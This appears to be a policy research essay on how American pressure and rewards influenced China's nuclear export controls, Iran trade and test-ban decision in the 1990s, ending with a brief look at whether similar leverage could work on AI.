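China first denied the press reports, then defended the deal in detail on 30 April. Its Foreign Ministry said that China had not been a member of the IAEA when it signed the contract in 1983, so the question of safeguards had not arisen. Algeria had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. China's legal argument was reasonable, but it raised concerns about what China might export next. China had promised in 1984 to require safeguards on its nuclear exports, and construction began several years later. It was applying the promise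 only to new contracts, and it later took the same approach to missile parts for Pakistan.

China had not hidden the deal from Washington either. Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for nonproliferation, had received a copy of the contract in 1988. Medeiros blames Kennedy's office for failing to pass it on, but the papers that Burr published show that Kennedy had sent the documents to the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau misplaced them and found them during a file search in March 1991.

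In May Robert Kimmitt, an under secretary of state, discussed the reactor in Beijing. He told a Chinese vice foreign minister that President Bush's upcoming decision on whether to renew China's MFN trade status "would inevitably be against the backdrop of China's actions". The vice minister objected to any such link. By then the dispute was nearly over, because Algeria's ambassador in Washington had said his government would let IAEA inspectors into the finished reactor. Later that month a Chinese diplomat handed the Americans a paper on the project and said China was encouraging Algeria to move quickly. Inspections began the next year.

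The outcome is weak evidence that threats work, because China gave up little. It kept the sale, and Algeria had to admit inspectors. China was also preparing to join the NPT, which would oblige it to require safeguards anyway. Medeiros thinks the dispute had a more lasting effect inside the Chinese government. The nuclear industry had controlled its own exports, with no formal input from the Foreign Ministry, but after the dispute the ministry began to review major contracts.

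The dispute also showed that Washington could expect little help from Europe. The French foreign minister brought up the reactor in talks in Beijing, but European governments and companies rejected making nuclear trade with China depend on what China exported. Many in France and Germany saw China as a long-term customer for nuclear power.

### What pressure achieved over Iran

China's nuclear trade with Iran was harder to stop because it broke no rule. Iran belonged to the NPT, and everything China supplied was under safeguards. The IAEA had found nothing wrong, even on two special visits to sites Iran had not declared. Washington wanted the trade to end anyway, because it believed Iran was using civilian projects to prepare to build a bomb.

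The trade began with a general agreement in June 1985, followed by training and several very small reactors. In 1991 China agreed to supply a machine for separating isotopes, similar to equipment that Iraq had used in its secret weapons programme. It agreed to sell a 20-megawatt research reactor in 1992, two 300-megawatt power reactors in 1993 and a uranium conversion plant in 1995. The conversion plant worried American officials most, because it would make the material that centrifuges enrich.

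China gave way twice, both times when it had a specific reason to please Washington. In 1992 it dropped the sale of the research reactor just before Congress voted on whether to override Bush's veto of conditions on China's MFN status. A Chinese nuclear official cited "technical reasons" for the decision. American officials said at the time that China would cancel the sale for good if it kept its trade status intact, and would otherwise feel free to sell the reactor. Congress did not override the veto, and the sale stayed cancelled.

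Washington relied more on persuasion to stop the sale of power reactors. In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave Foreign Minister Qian Qichen an intelligence report on Iran's attempts to buy enriched uranium and smuggle in nuclear parts. Qian defended the trade at the time, but in September he told Christopher that the reactor sale was "suspended for the time being". Chinese officials said the deal had financial and technical problems, which may well have been true.

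China had not changed its policy in either case. It still held the contract for the conversion plant and still maintained that it had every right to trade with Iran. Medeiros calls the concessions tactical.

### The ring magnets

In February 1996, the *Washington Times* revealed a $70,000 Chinese sale of ring magnets to Pakistan. The sale put some $10 billion of American business with China at risk.

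The risk came from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act, which Congress passed in 1994. It required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully aided or abetted" another in acquiring a nuclear explosive or bomb material outside safeguards. The harshest penalty would have affected loans from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances purchases of American exports. The president might have had to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China.

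The threat was therefore aimed at American exporters as well as at China. According to Kan, Boeing and the reactor builder Westinghouse had business at stake. Kan also reports that officials considered imposing sanctions and then waiving them, or penalising only the China National Nuclear Corporation, the parent of the company that had sold the magnets. At the end of February Christopher told the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he looked for more evidence. Einhorn, the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, told Congress that the freeze lasted for the three months it took to settle the dispute (*Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with China*, 1998). Medeiros adds that Washington deliberately acted as if sanctions were already in force.

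Because of the word "wilfully", the talks became an inquiry into what China's leaders had known. John Deutch, the director of the CIA, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. The defense secretary agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. Observers noted that these were the agencies with an interest in promoting trade.

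Chinese leaders insisted that they had not known about the magnets. That denial protected China from sanctions, but it also implied that the government could not supervise its own nuclear companies. Chinese leaders would then have found it difficult to argue that the country's export controls needed no improvement.

Christopher and Qian worked out the basis of a settlement in The Hague on 19 April. On 10 May the State Department announced that it had no evidence of wilful help by the Chinese government and would impose no sanctions. China had reaffirmed its existing commitments, agreed to talks on export controls, and promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. It published that promise on 11 May.

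The published promise did not mention ring magnets or define "assistance". Nicholas Burns, the State Department's spokesman, said that China had privately confirmed that the promise covered magnets. "These were not winks and nods and smiles," he told reporters. But another senior official said there was no guarantee that China defined assistance the same way the United States did.

The pledge came into doubt within months. In October the *Washington Times* reported a CIA finding that the company that had sold the magnets had also sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded plants in Pakistan. Chinese technicians had reportedly been preparing to install the equipment in September. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its pledge, but did not say whether the goods had left China before May.

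In a later report covering the second half of 1996, the CIA's director called China the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Einhorn told Congress in 1998 that he knew of no Chinese equipment or material reaching Pakistan's uninspected programme since the pledge. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The administration had reason to judge China leniently, because by then it wanted to put the 1985 agreement into effect and could do so only if it found that China had kept its word.

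### The four American conditions

Congress had let the 1985 agreement stand but had passed a law that it could not take effect until the president certified, essentially, that China was not helping any other country acquire nuclear weapons. He also had to certify that China would use American nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes (Diamond 1998, *Clinton Moves to Implement Sino-U.S. Nuclear Agreement*). After the Tiananmen killings, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Neither Reagan nor Bush made the certifications.

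Einhorn dates the start of talks on reviving the agreement to early 1995, before the magnet sale became public. Medeiros places the main negotiations between June 1996 and October 1997. The United States set four conditions:

- China had to end its help to Pakistan's nuclear explosive programme and to Pakistani facilities without safeguards.
- It had to curtail its nuclear cooperation with Iran, including projects under safeguards.
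- It had to set up effective controls on exports of nuclear and dual-use goods.
- It had to take part in multilateral nuclear export controls.

Einhorn told Congress that these goals satisfied American law and in some cases went beyond what it required. The condition on Iran most obviously did so, because Chinese projects there were civilian and open to inspectors. China's promise of May 1996 had largely met the condition on Pakistan, at least on paper.

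### What the new rules contained

China began to meet the condition on export controls on 27 May 1997, when its cabinet, the State Council, sent a circular to ministries and companies. Medeiros gives both 17 May and 27 May as the date, but an English text of the *Circular of the State Council Concerning the Relevant Issues in Strict Implementation* (1997) is dated 27 May.

The circular allowed only the China National Nuclear Corporation and other companies chosen by the government to export nuclear goods. It prohibited sales of nuclear or dual-use goods to facilities without safeguards and, at Washington's request, exchanges of scientists and technical information with them. Sales to countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, required extra steps. The exporter had to check that any nuclear facility involved was under safeguards, the buyer's government had to certify how it would use the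 goods, and the Foreign Ministry, the trade ministry and the China Atomic Energy Agency all had to approve.

This last agency was hardly independent. The circular calls it the "China Atomic Energy Agency (China National Nuclear Industrial Corporation)", so the body that checked exports belonged to the main exporter. Medeiros found that the same person often held senior posts in both and carried a separate business card for each. The government separated them only in 1998.

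In June China published an interim list of dual-use goods that matched the one used by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). American officials welcomed these steps but kept pressing for detailed public regulations, which Premier Li Peng issued on 10 September. The table uses Medeiros's account of the old and new rules.

| | Internal rules before 1997 | Regulations of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods | Major nuclear items, with no reference to international lists | A public list identical to the NSG's main list |
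| Approval | No licensing system, and no clear division of duties between ministries | Licences, with a formal review by the Foreign Ministry, the trade ministry and the atomic energy agency |
| Penalties | None | Civil and criminal |
| Unlisted goods | No public power to stop a sale | A partial catch-all clause |
| Dual-use goods | Not covered | Left to the May circular until separate regulations appeared in June 1998 |

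A catch-all clause lets a government block the export of unlisted goods if they might help someone build a weapon. Without one, a company can sell anything that the people who wrote the control list overlooked or did not yet know about. China had used such a gap to defend the magnet sale.

Accounts of the penalties differ. Benjamin Gilman, chairman of the House Committee on International Relations, complained of "the complete absence of any penalties or sanctions" in the Chinese decrees. His remark is in *Implementation of the U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998), the committee's record of the hearing at which Einhorn testified. Gilman was arguing against going ahead with the agreement. But the two accounts could both be true if the regulations made offenders liable under other Chinese laws and set no punishments of their own.

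When China joined the Zangger Committee on 16 October, its ambassador, Li Changhe, explained the new controls. According to the US State Department's *China's Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998), he confirmed that the government could stop exports of unlisted goods. He also said that China prohibited any exchange of nuclear weapons technology or information with other countries, and any help with nuclear explosive devices. Medeiros thinks these bans closed a major loophole. The May 1996 promise had covered only "facilities", which still allowed Chinese scientists to advise Pakistan on bomb design.

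Gilman wanted to know why the administration had not insisted that China join the NSG. China had copied the group's lists but not its requirement of full-scope safeguards.

### The summit and the promise on Iran

The condition on Iran was the hardest of the four to settle. The negotiators did not finish until 29 October 1997, the day President Clinton received Jiang Zemin at the White House. China agreed to cancel the two power reactors and the uranium conversion plant and to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It would complete only a tiny research reactor and a factory for the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel. Qian gave Secretary of State Madeleine Albright the promise in writing.

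Giving up the reactor sale was a small concession because China had already suspended it two years earlier, citing money and technical problems. The conversion plant was a larger concession because China still had a contract to supply it. The promise about future projects was the most unusual because China was giving up trade that the NPT protects. Iran was also a growing source of oil and a loyal buyer of Chinese weapons, and Beijing wanted Iran's help in keeping Islamic militancy out of Xinjiang, in western China.

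Some in the Chinese military and defence industry opposed the promise, along with a similar one on cruise missiles, because they thought China would get nothing in return. But Jiang was in a strong position to overrule them. Deng Xiaoping had died in February, Hong Kong had returned to Chinese rule in July, and in September Jiang had removed a leading rival at a Communist Party congress.

Clinton announced at the summit that he would make the certifications, and signed them on 12 January 1998. The agreement took effect in March, after Congress let the review period pass without blocking it. It made China eligible to buy American nuclear equipment, but each sale needed a licence, and Washington could refuse new licences and revoke old ones. Lee Hamilton, the senior Democrat on Gilman's committee, described this as keeping "a stick alongside the carrot".

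Some members of Congress wanted to delay the agreement until China also improved its conduct on missiles and chemicals. Einhorn admitted that progress there had lagged, but he argued that the law set nuclear conditions and that adding others would be "moving the goalposts". If China met the terms and the United States did not "keep our end of the bargain", he said, China would be reluctant to accept American proposals on anything else. He was right about the incentives, because China would have had little reason to make another difficult promise to a government that had just added conditions to the last deal.

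In January 1998, before the agreement had taken effect, American intelligence intercepted messages between an Iranian nuclear research centre and the company that had sold the ring magnets. The two were negotiating a "life-long supply" of hundreds of tons of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, a chemical needed for uranium conversion. American officials raised the matter in February, and the Chinese government investigated and stopped the deal. It had a strong reason to act, because Congress was still reviewing the agreement. But China's own controls had not caught the negotiations, even though it had promised three months earlier to end its nuclear trade with Iran.

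China issued its regulations on dual-use nuclear exports on 17 June 1998, within the deadline it had announced the previous October. By then the agreement had been in force for three months. The timing is some evidence, though not very strong, that China cared about more than the reward. A government that cared only about the reward might have stalled after getting it, but China still had reason to comply because Clinton was due to visit later that month and Washington still controlled the licences.

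### Reactors or a successful summit?

American officials told Congress that China wanted American reactors. Einhorn said that the Chinese thought highly of American nuclear equipment and had "made plain their interest" in working with American companies. Medeiros argues instead that China's leaders accepted the American terms mainly to make the summit a success, and that China's nuclear industry had little interest in buying from the United States.

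His evidence about the industry comes partly from interviews. China had already bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia, and was struggling to fit the different designs into one system. Some Chinese specialists feared that American companies would use China as a testing ground for their newest models. No one had started building a reactor in the United States for years, so China had no working example of these models to inspect. By 2002 it had bought no American reactors, only non-nuclear equipment such as steam generators.

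Some of this evidence dates from after the bargain. Medeiros points out that Premier Zhu Rongji ordered the nuclear industry to cut costs and staff, though Zhu gave those orders in 1998 and 1999. They help explain why China didn't buy reactors after the agreement took effect, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials had hoped to buy when they were negotiating in 1996 and 1997.

China eventually became an important customer. Pan writes in the *Foreign Service Journal* that the US government approved the sale of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor and its underlying technology to China in 2006. China became the first country to build the design and now operates more AP1000s than the United States. The sale came nine years after the summit, so it isn't evidence of what China wanted in 1997. But Medeiros, writing in 2002, may have underestimated the value to China of being able to buy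 American reactors later.

There is better evidence that the leaders wanted a successful summit. Jiang's trip was the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since 1985, and he spent a week in Shanghai preparing for it with China's leading specialists on America. Many Chinese officials saw the visit as the final return to normal relations after Tiananmen. The two governments hoped to announce a "constructive strategic partnership". Clinton also needed a success, and the White House's *China Nuclear Certification* (1998) presented the agreement as proof that engagement with China was "achieving concrete results".

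According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the two governments timed the agreement's main steps for meetings between their leaders, beginning in April 1984, when Reagan watched officials initial the text.

Medeiros reports that the CIA consistently found that China was keeping its nuclear promise on Iran from 1997 to 2001, even though relations with the United States collapsed after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. China's record on its missile promises was much worse over the same years. The hope of a good summit explains why China made the nuclear promise in October 1997, but something else must have helped to keep it in place after relations collapsed. China may have valued its access to American technology more than Medeiros allows, or some of its officials may have come to share the American worry about Iran.

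Pakistan is a less certain case. The American arms control agency reported in 1998 that there were still "some contacts" between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and in 2002 the CIA could not rule out that they were continuing.

Hu Weixing's argument that the nuclear industry wanted export reform in order to get foreign reactors fits the late 1980s quite well. Medeiros himself cites Hu when he explains why the industry supported joining the NPT. The argument fits 1997 less well, since by then China could already buy reactors from three other countries.

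The industry was also the source of the problem. In 1988 the government had turned the nuclear ministry into a corporation so that it would depend less on state money, which gave it a stronger reason to export. A subsidiary of this corporation sold the magnets. Industry leaders had attended the IAEA's annual conference since 1984 and knew what other suppliers expected. On 9 September 1997, the day before the regulations came out, the industry's newspaper ran a special issue on nonproliferation, though this may only have been a state newspaper explaining a new state policy.

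### Would China have published the rules anyway?

The September 1997 regulations are a good case for the four tests, because China had its own reasons to issue them as well as an American condition to meet.

Both the timing and the details of China's export controls fit closely with American influence. Washington asked for an effective system of controls. China sent out a circular in May and a list in June, and issued the regulations seven weeks before the summit where it hoped to conclude the bargain. The circular covered scientific exchanges because the Americans had asked for that, and China followed with public regulations when Washington said a circular wasn't enough.

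It is harder to say what China would have done without the conditions. The magnet affair had already exposed the weakness of the internal rules, and Medeiros writes that the government spent the next year and a half working on new ones. If so, some of that work would probably have happened even without talks on the 1985 agreement. But the United States played a large part in the affair itself. American intelligence discovered the sale, an American newspaper reported it, and an American law turned it into a crisis.

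Without foreign pressure, Chinese officials might well have issued only another internal order. The government had controlled nuclear exports this way until then, and Medeiros says that Chinese companies tended to treat such orders as general guidance. Washington wanted a public list because foreign governments could hold China to it, and Beijing might have preferred not to publish one for the same reason.

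China's export rules for other weapons support this view. Its chemical rules of 1995 prepared it for a treaty that would require them, while its missile rules of 2002 followed a promise to Washington. The nuclear rules were more like the missile rules, because no treaty required China to publish them.

The test of sacrifice helps less here than it does with Iran. The regulations cancelled no sales and cost the industry little at first, though China could no longer use the excuse that it had accepted no list of dual-use goods. China adopted the NSG's dual-use list without joining the NSG, even though the list went beyond what the NPT or the Zangger Committee required. That decision is hard to explain without the American conditions.

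Medeiros rates American influence on the export regulations as only "supportive". That looks too low for the rules China issued in 1997 and 1998, though it is fair as an answer to whether China would ever have tightened its nuclear controls. Without American influence, China would probably still have written some rules after the magnet affair, but later, with fewer dual-use goods on the list, and perhaps without publishing them.

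## Internal learning: did Chinese officials and experts change their minds?

China's 1997 promise on nuclear trade with Iran outlasted the good relations that had produced it, perhaps because Chinese officials had come to think such trade was dangerous, or at least bad for China. A foreign government would much prefer such a change of mind to a bargain, because it would not have to keep offering China something in return.

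### What would count as learning

In his 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation*, Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether Chinese officials had changed their view of the world or only their tactics. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, summarises the two possibilities. Officials who had learned would have embraced "cooperative security", the idea that rivals can make each other safer by agreeing to limit their weapons. Those who had only adapted would still be trying to increase China's relative power. They would take part in arms control to improve China's image and preserve the peace its economy needed, but would leave the burden of disarming to the superpowers, which Johnston called free riding.

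That is a demanding standard for learning. An official who decides that a nuclear-armed Iran would be bad for China has changed his mind about something important without embracing cooperative security. This smaller change is enough to explain why China stopped a particular export.

Johnston's later book on China's conduct in international institutions, *Social States*, adds another possibility. He distinguishes persuasion, in which argument changes what people believe, from mimicking and social influence. A newcomer mimics when it copies the rest of a group because it is unsure how to behave. Under social influence, a government conforms because it wants other governments' approval or fears being shamed. It cares about its reputation for the sake of status rather than aid or trade, and its officials may keep their earlier beliefs.

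Officials' internal discussions before China signed a treaty can help distinguish these explanations. If officials had learned, some should have argued that the treaty's limits made China safer, and that argument should have influenced the decision. If they wanted status, they should have disliked the limits but accepted them because refusing would isolate China. If they had merely adapted, they should have accepted limits that required them to give up little and resisted the rest.

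### Where the experts came from

Around 1980, hardly anyone in the Chinese government worked on arms control. China attended a United Nations special session on disarmament in 1978 and in 1980 joined the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva where governments negotiate arms treaties. Its diplomats now needed people who could read other countries' proposals and draft replies. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials. Li Changhe, who would later explain China's export rules to the Zangger Committee, became its director, and Sha Zukang rose to be his deputy. Qian Jiadong, who became disarmament ambassador in 1983, knew nothing about arms control, but he had been Zhou Enlai's secretary and the leadership trusted him.

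The diplomats could not judge technical proposals on their own, so soldiers and engineers joined them. The army's intelligence department began sending officers to Geneva in about 1982, and more than 20 had served there by 2001. COSTIND, the commission that ran the defence industries, formed a group of three to five people at its information centre in 1983. The nuclear weapons scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Sichuan and at its Beijing branch, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, took up arms control only in the late 1980s. At about the same time, Huang Zuwei, a senior aerospace scientist, formed a five-man group in the aerospace ministry. Its members spent ten days by the sea each year discussing one another's papers, and advised the Foreign Ministry without pay.

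At first these people barely knew each other. One retired diplomat told Medeiros that he first met colleagues from the army and the defence industry on his first trip to Geneva. In October 1986 more than 50 specialists met at the resort of Beidaihe, mainly to discuss the superpower arms race and President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Nobody from the nuclear weapons or aerospace institutes gave a paper. By the early 1990s, 10 to 20 leading experts, including weapons scientists, were meeting every month or two.

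Foreign scientists contributed to this. The main regular meeting was a seminar that two Chinese institutes and a Rome-based school on disarmament held every two years from 1988. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel helped the weapons designers in Beijing write their grant application to the American MacArthur Foundation, which then helped pay for the first seminar. Eight foreigners attended in 1988 and 50 in 2000.

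| Exchange | Began | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships at Stanford University | Early 1980s | More than 20 by 2000 |
| Seminar with the Rome-based school | 1988 | 58 in 1988, 85 in 1992, 97 in 2000 |
| Meetings with the US National Academy of Sciences | 1988 | 8 at the first meeting, 28 at the third, in 1992 |
| Summer school of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group | 1989 | Almost 50 by 2001 |
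| Courses at the Monterey Institute in California | 1999 | Four Foreign Ministry officials a year |

The American and Chinese governments did less. In 1995 their nuclear weapons laboratories began holding joint workshops on verifying treaties and guarding nuclear material. The workshops ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The Foreign Ministry used its new expertise to gain a say over exports. From the mid-1980s, exporters needed its clearance to sell advanced weapons or to sell arms to sensitive regions, and from 1989 it sat with the army on a high-level body that reviewed arms sales. In autumn 1997, while the rest of the government was cutting staff, the ministry turned its disarmament division of 15 diplomats into a department of about 40 under Sha. The change also gave the arms controllers a director-general, who carried more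 weight with other ministries than a division chief.

The ministry's seat on a committee did not give it control over arms sales. Gill and Medeiros describe how its American department received a draft of the MTCR guidelines without knowing that another part of the ministry was negotiating the sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, approved such deals without most officials knowing. When the ministry objected to arms sales, officials of Poly Technologies, the army company behind the Saudi deal, answered that they were raising money for China's modernisation, "a glorious mission that should claim precedence over all others". Reorganisations in 1998 and 1999 appear to have weakened the ministry's say over missiles and conventional arms, although the new rules on dual-use nuclear goods had given it more say over those goods.

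### From the seminar to the decision

To change policy by changing their own minds, the experts had to take in new ideas, write papers that officials read, and win the argument when leaders made a decision. Participant lists show who attended the meetings, and many of the participants' later careers can be traced. Several of Stanford's first visitors returned to China and founded research programmes in the army and the government institutes. Two of von Hippel's visitors, Shen Dingli and Li Bin, built teaching programmes at major universities, and some of Shen's students joined the Foreign Ministry. None of this shows that anyone came to agree with the Americans. Former visitors said that Stanford had introduced them to Western thinking, but they may have studied it in order to argue against it.

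The number of papers on arms control did grow. COSTIND's information centre began circulating internal newsletters in the mid-1980s, and China's main academic journals published 25 articles on the subject in 1994–1995 and more than 40 in 1999–2000. The clearest case of a paper becoming policy dates from 1984, when Premier Zhao Ziyang asked for a study of Reagan's missile defence plans and its arguments became China's official position. But Zhao had already decided that the question mattered, and the position China adopted was opposition to an American programme.

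Some of the new expertise served exporters, who learned the nonproliferation rules without coming to believe in them. In 1991 Great Wall and China Precision Machinery, the two companies the United States sanctioned that year, helped lead a network of aerospace exporters that studied foreign arms markets. The network published 28 issues of a journal, *Foreign Defence Markets*, between 1991 and 1997. According to Medeiros, much of the network's work examined what the MTCR would forbid, so that the companies could sell as much as possible.

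The evidence is weakest on whether advice changed any decisions. Johnston and a colleague reported that the American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation apparently helped persuade the weapons designers in Beijing to support joining the NPT. That would be a real change of mind, but one institute's support did not decide the matter, and the leaders had other reasons to join. Medeiros, who repeats the story, says that this kind of influence is hard to document and that most of the evidence is anecdotal or rests on timing. He is also not a neutral source, since he worked at the Monterey centre whose courses he praises.

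In the best-documented case, American scientists critical of missile defence explained to their Chinese colleagues how systems built against shorter-range missiles could undermine the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Chinese scientists began working on the problem themselves, and in the mid-1990s they pressed the Foreign Ministry to raise it with the United States. The ministry did, and by 1999 it was running an international campaign against American missile defence. Experts who learned from foreigners could therefore change Chinese policy, but they did not necessarily make it more restrained.

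### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is hard to explain if China only adapted. Joining the NPT had not restricted China's nuclear arsenal, but a test ban would limit the arsenal's development at an awkward time. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and told the next administration to seek an international ban by 1996. Gallagher explains that China was then partway through a series of tests. It wanted smaller warheads for mobile missiles, which an enemy would find harder to destroy than missiles in silos, and safety features to prevent accidental explosions. It was also considering missiles that carried several warheads each.

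China had less test data to draw on than its rivals. By 1996 it had carried out 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and 210 by France. (Britain had carried out only 45 but had access to American data.) A country with few past tests can be less confident that a warhead will still work after it is altered. China's computers were also less able to simulate an explosion.

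The government argued over the treaty for more than two years. The Second Artillery, the secretive force that operates China's nuclear missiles, took part in discussions between ministries for the first time. Weapons scientists and many in the army said that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They worried that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and might one day build effective missile defences. The Foreign Ministry answered that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It also argued that a test ban would strengthen the NPT, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and help preserve the peaceful conditions that economic growth required.

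Gill and Medeiros, who reconstructed this debate, found that the two sides did not divide neatly. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign a test ban unconditionally. Zou Yunhua, the army colonel who had argued for the NPT in 1990, had already called a test ban "an inevitable development" in 1994. The leaders eventually sided with the Foreign Ministry.

Johnston had predicted, from evidence up to the autumn of 1995, that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit itself to a complete test ban in 1996 if that held back its weapons. Instead, China made several concessions and signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. China dropped its request for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, meant for economic development. It stopped insisting that the nuclear powers also promise not to use their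 weapons first. It also agreed to let countries use their own satellites and sensors to support a request for an inspection, although few countries had good ones and China feared that inspectors might spy.

Gallagher agrees that Johnston's prediction failed but denies that China had learned to think about arms control as Americans and Russians did. In her view, Chinese leaders signed because the superpowers seemed to be moving toward China's own ideas. In 1982 China had said it would stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons if the superpowers did the same and halved their arsenals. By the mid-1990s, Gallagher argues, the superpowers had more or less met those terms, and Chinese officials concluded that a small arsenal without further tests would be enough to deter an attack.

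One weakness in her account is that China's old terms can't have bound it very tightly. China had already made its demand for cuts vaguer by 1988, and it still refused to negotiate over the size of its own arsenal after the superpowers had made large cuts. Her last point also describes a change of mind. If Chinese leaders decided that the world had become safe enough for China to do without new tests, they had learned something about their own interests, even if they hadn't learned it from Americans.

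The Foreign Ministry's argument about China's image is direct evidence that concern for status influenced the decision, and so are the deep reservations of the people who lost the argument. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's arms control centre that is sympathetic to Beijing, lists among China's motives a wish "to meet the trend of the modern world". Isolation probably mattered most at the end, when China was the only country still testing. But it can't explain the original commitment. China declared on 5 October 1993 that it would help conclude a treaty by 1996, and Gill and Medeiros think its leaders had by then decided in principle to sign, before France's last tests and Japan's aid cuts. Those leaders may have assumed that China could go on testing until the treaty took legal effect. If so, the pressure of 1995 and 1996 took away that option after they had already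 made the commitment.

China may have given up less than it seemed to by accepting the test ban treaty. It conducted six nuclear tests in the 25 months from June 1994, more than double its usual rate, and for the first time it tested in July and August. In early June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. Gill and Medeiros suspect that it had taken some of its bargaining positions partly to gain time. Its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions looks like one of these. American scientists had argued in meetings with Chinese colleagues that such explosions made no economic sense, as the Soviet Union had found, so the Chinese experts, at least, had heard the case against them.

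In 1999, answering the charge that it had stolen warhead designs, the Chinese government said that its scientists had mastered miniaturised warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, though a government accused of theft has an obvious reason to say this. If the claim is true, the leaders could sign the ban with more confidence. Experts from the weapons laboratory and the army insisted that the ban would halt or slow the development of new warheads, but they had reason to stress the sacrifice.

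Concern for status and the smaller sacrifice involved best explain the decision. The Foreign Ministry won mainly by appealing to China's standing, after the weapons scientists had rushed through as many tests as they could. Learning played a smaller part. Gill and Medeiros observe that supporters defended the treaty as serving China's national interest rather than a wider ideal of shared security. This counts against the idea that they had come to believe in cooperative security, though some officials may still have changed their view of what the national interest required.

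China's later conduct does not show whether its officials changed their minds. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, and the United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002. Each gave China a reason to resume testing. Yet Gallagher reported in 2019 that China had kept its testing moratorium and was promising to ratify the test ban treaty as soon as the United States did. China was still urging countries to uphold that treaty in November 2025, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. A government whose officials had changed their minds would behave this way, but so would one that cared about status, because a full-scale nuclear test is very hard to hide.

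### Nuclear goods and missiles

Exports are a better test of whether officials changed their minds, since a company can ship a furnace or a guidance part without anyone abroad noticing. Some Chinese views on nuclear exports did change. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, specialists in its nuclear industry first began to study safeguards and export controls, and the industry's leaders learned at the agency's meetings what other suppliers did. Gallagher writes that by the early 1990s China had come to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a security problem, particularly in India's case, and no longer mainly as developing countries' resistance to the great powers. This gave China a reason of its own to support the NPT. Officials then learned from the ring magnet affair of 1996 how little they knew about what Chinese companies were selling.

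Even here the change had limits. China went on helping Pakistan, and although it kept its promise on Iran, its officials did not talk as if they had given up the trade on principle. In December 1997, less than two months after the summit, an authoritative Foreign Ministry official implied to Gill and Medeiros that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran. China still officially described the reactor sale as "suspended", while Washington called it cancelled. The official may only have been protecting a bargaining position, but his remark is more consistent with a political deal than with a belief that the trade was dangerous.

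China also had experts on missiles, but their views hardly changed. Attending the first meeting with the US National Academy of Sciences in 1988 led Huang Zuwei to form his group. Another group formed in the early 1990s at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds surface-to-surface missiles, and advised the diplomats who negotiated with Washington. But knowing the rules and meeting foreigners did not produce agreement when no treaty backed the rules and China tied the issue to American arms sales to Taiwan.

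Medeiros concludes that acceptance of a norm matters more for lasting change than China's foreign policy priorities or the government's capacity to enforce its rules. His two cases support him on capacity, since China could train staff and write regulations once its leaders wanted to. They are less useful for separating the influence of China's views of the norm from that of its foreign policy, because both worked against restraint on missiles.

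### Did pressure create the experts?

Sceptics can point out that China's basic approach to its own weapons has changed little. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argues that China has its own arms control tradition, which protects military modernisation, puts new capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals, and keeps much secret. A country with that tradition could sign treaties for 30 years without learning in Johnston's sense. Medeiros himself says growing expertise made the Chinese "more sophisticated interlocutors and adversaries", as one would expect if the government had adapted well.

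Pressure helped push China to train the experts who might change their minds, but Medeiros finds that China's own participation in international negotiations created far more of the demand for them. A government that joins a negotiation needs experts for as long as the talks last, whether or not anyone is threatening it. He gives American policy only a supporting role. Scientists at the launch vehicle academy said that the American sanctions of 1991 had helped make them pay attention to agreements such as the MTCR. Negotiations over the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement did the same for the nuclear industry, and Reagan's missile defence plans prompted the conference at Beidaihe.

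Those experts came to different views depending on the subject. American pressure over nuclear trade produced specialists who could connect the rules to a danger China already had reason to fear, while pressure over missiles produced specialists who looked for gaps in the rules. Experts also did not always favour restraint. The Foreign Ministry's own arms controllers had opposed Jiang Zemin's missile promise of June 1998.

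## Whether American pressure and rewards would move China on AI

In the 1990s the United States got China to limit some of its nuclear and missile exports by offering things it wanted and threatening things it feared. Doing the same over AI would depend on four premises:

- The United States has something that China wants.
- American officials can see whether China is keeping its promises.
- They ask for conduct that the Chinese government can control.
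- They keep their security demands apart from commercial rivalry, so that China can expect the pressure to end once it complies.

None of these held completely even then. China's nuclear industry may not have cared much about American reactors. Washington did not become alarmed about the Algerian reactor until eight years after China agreed to supply it. Leaders in Beijing may not have known about the ring magnets. Taiwan kept coming up in the missile talks.

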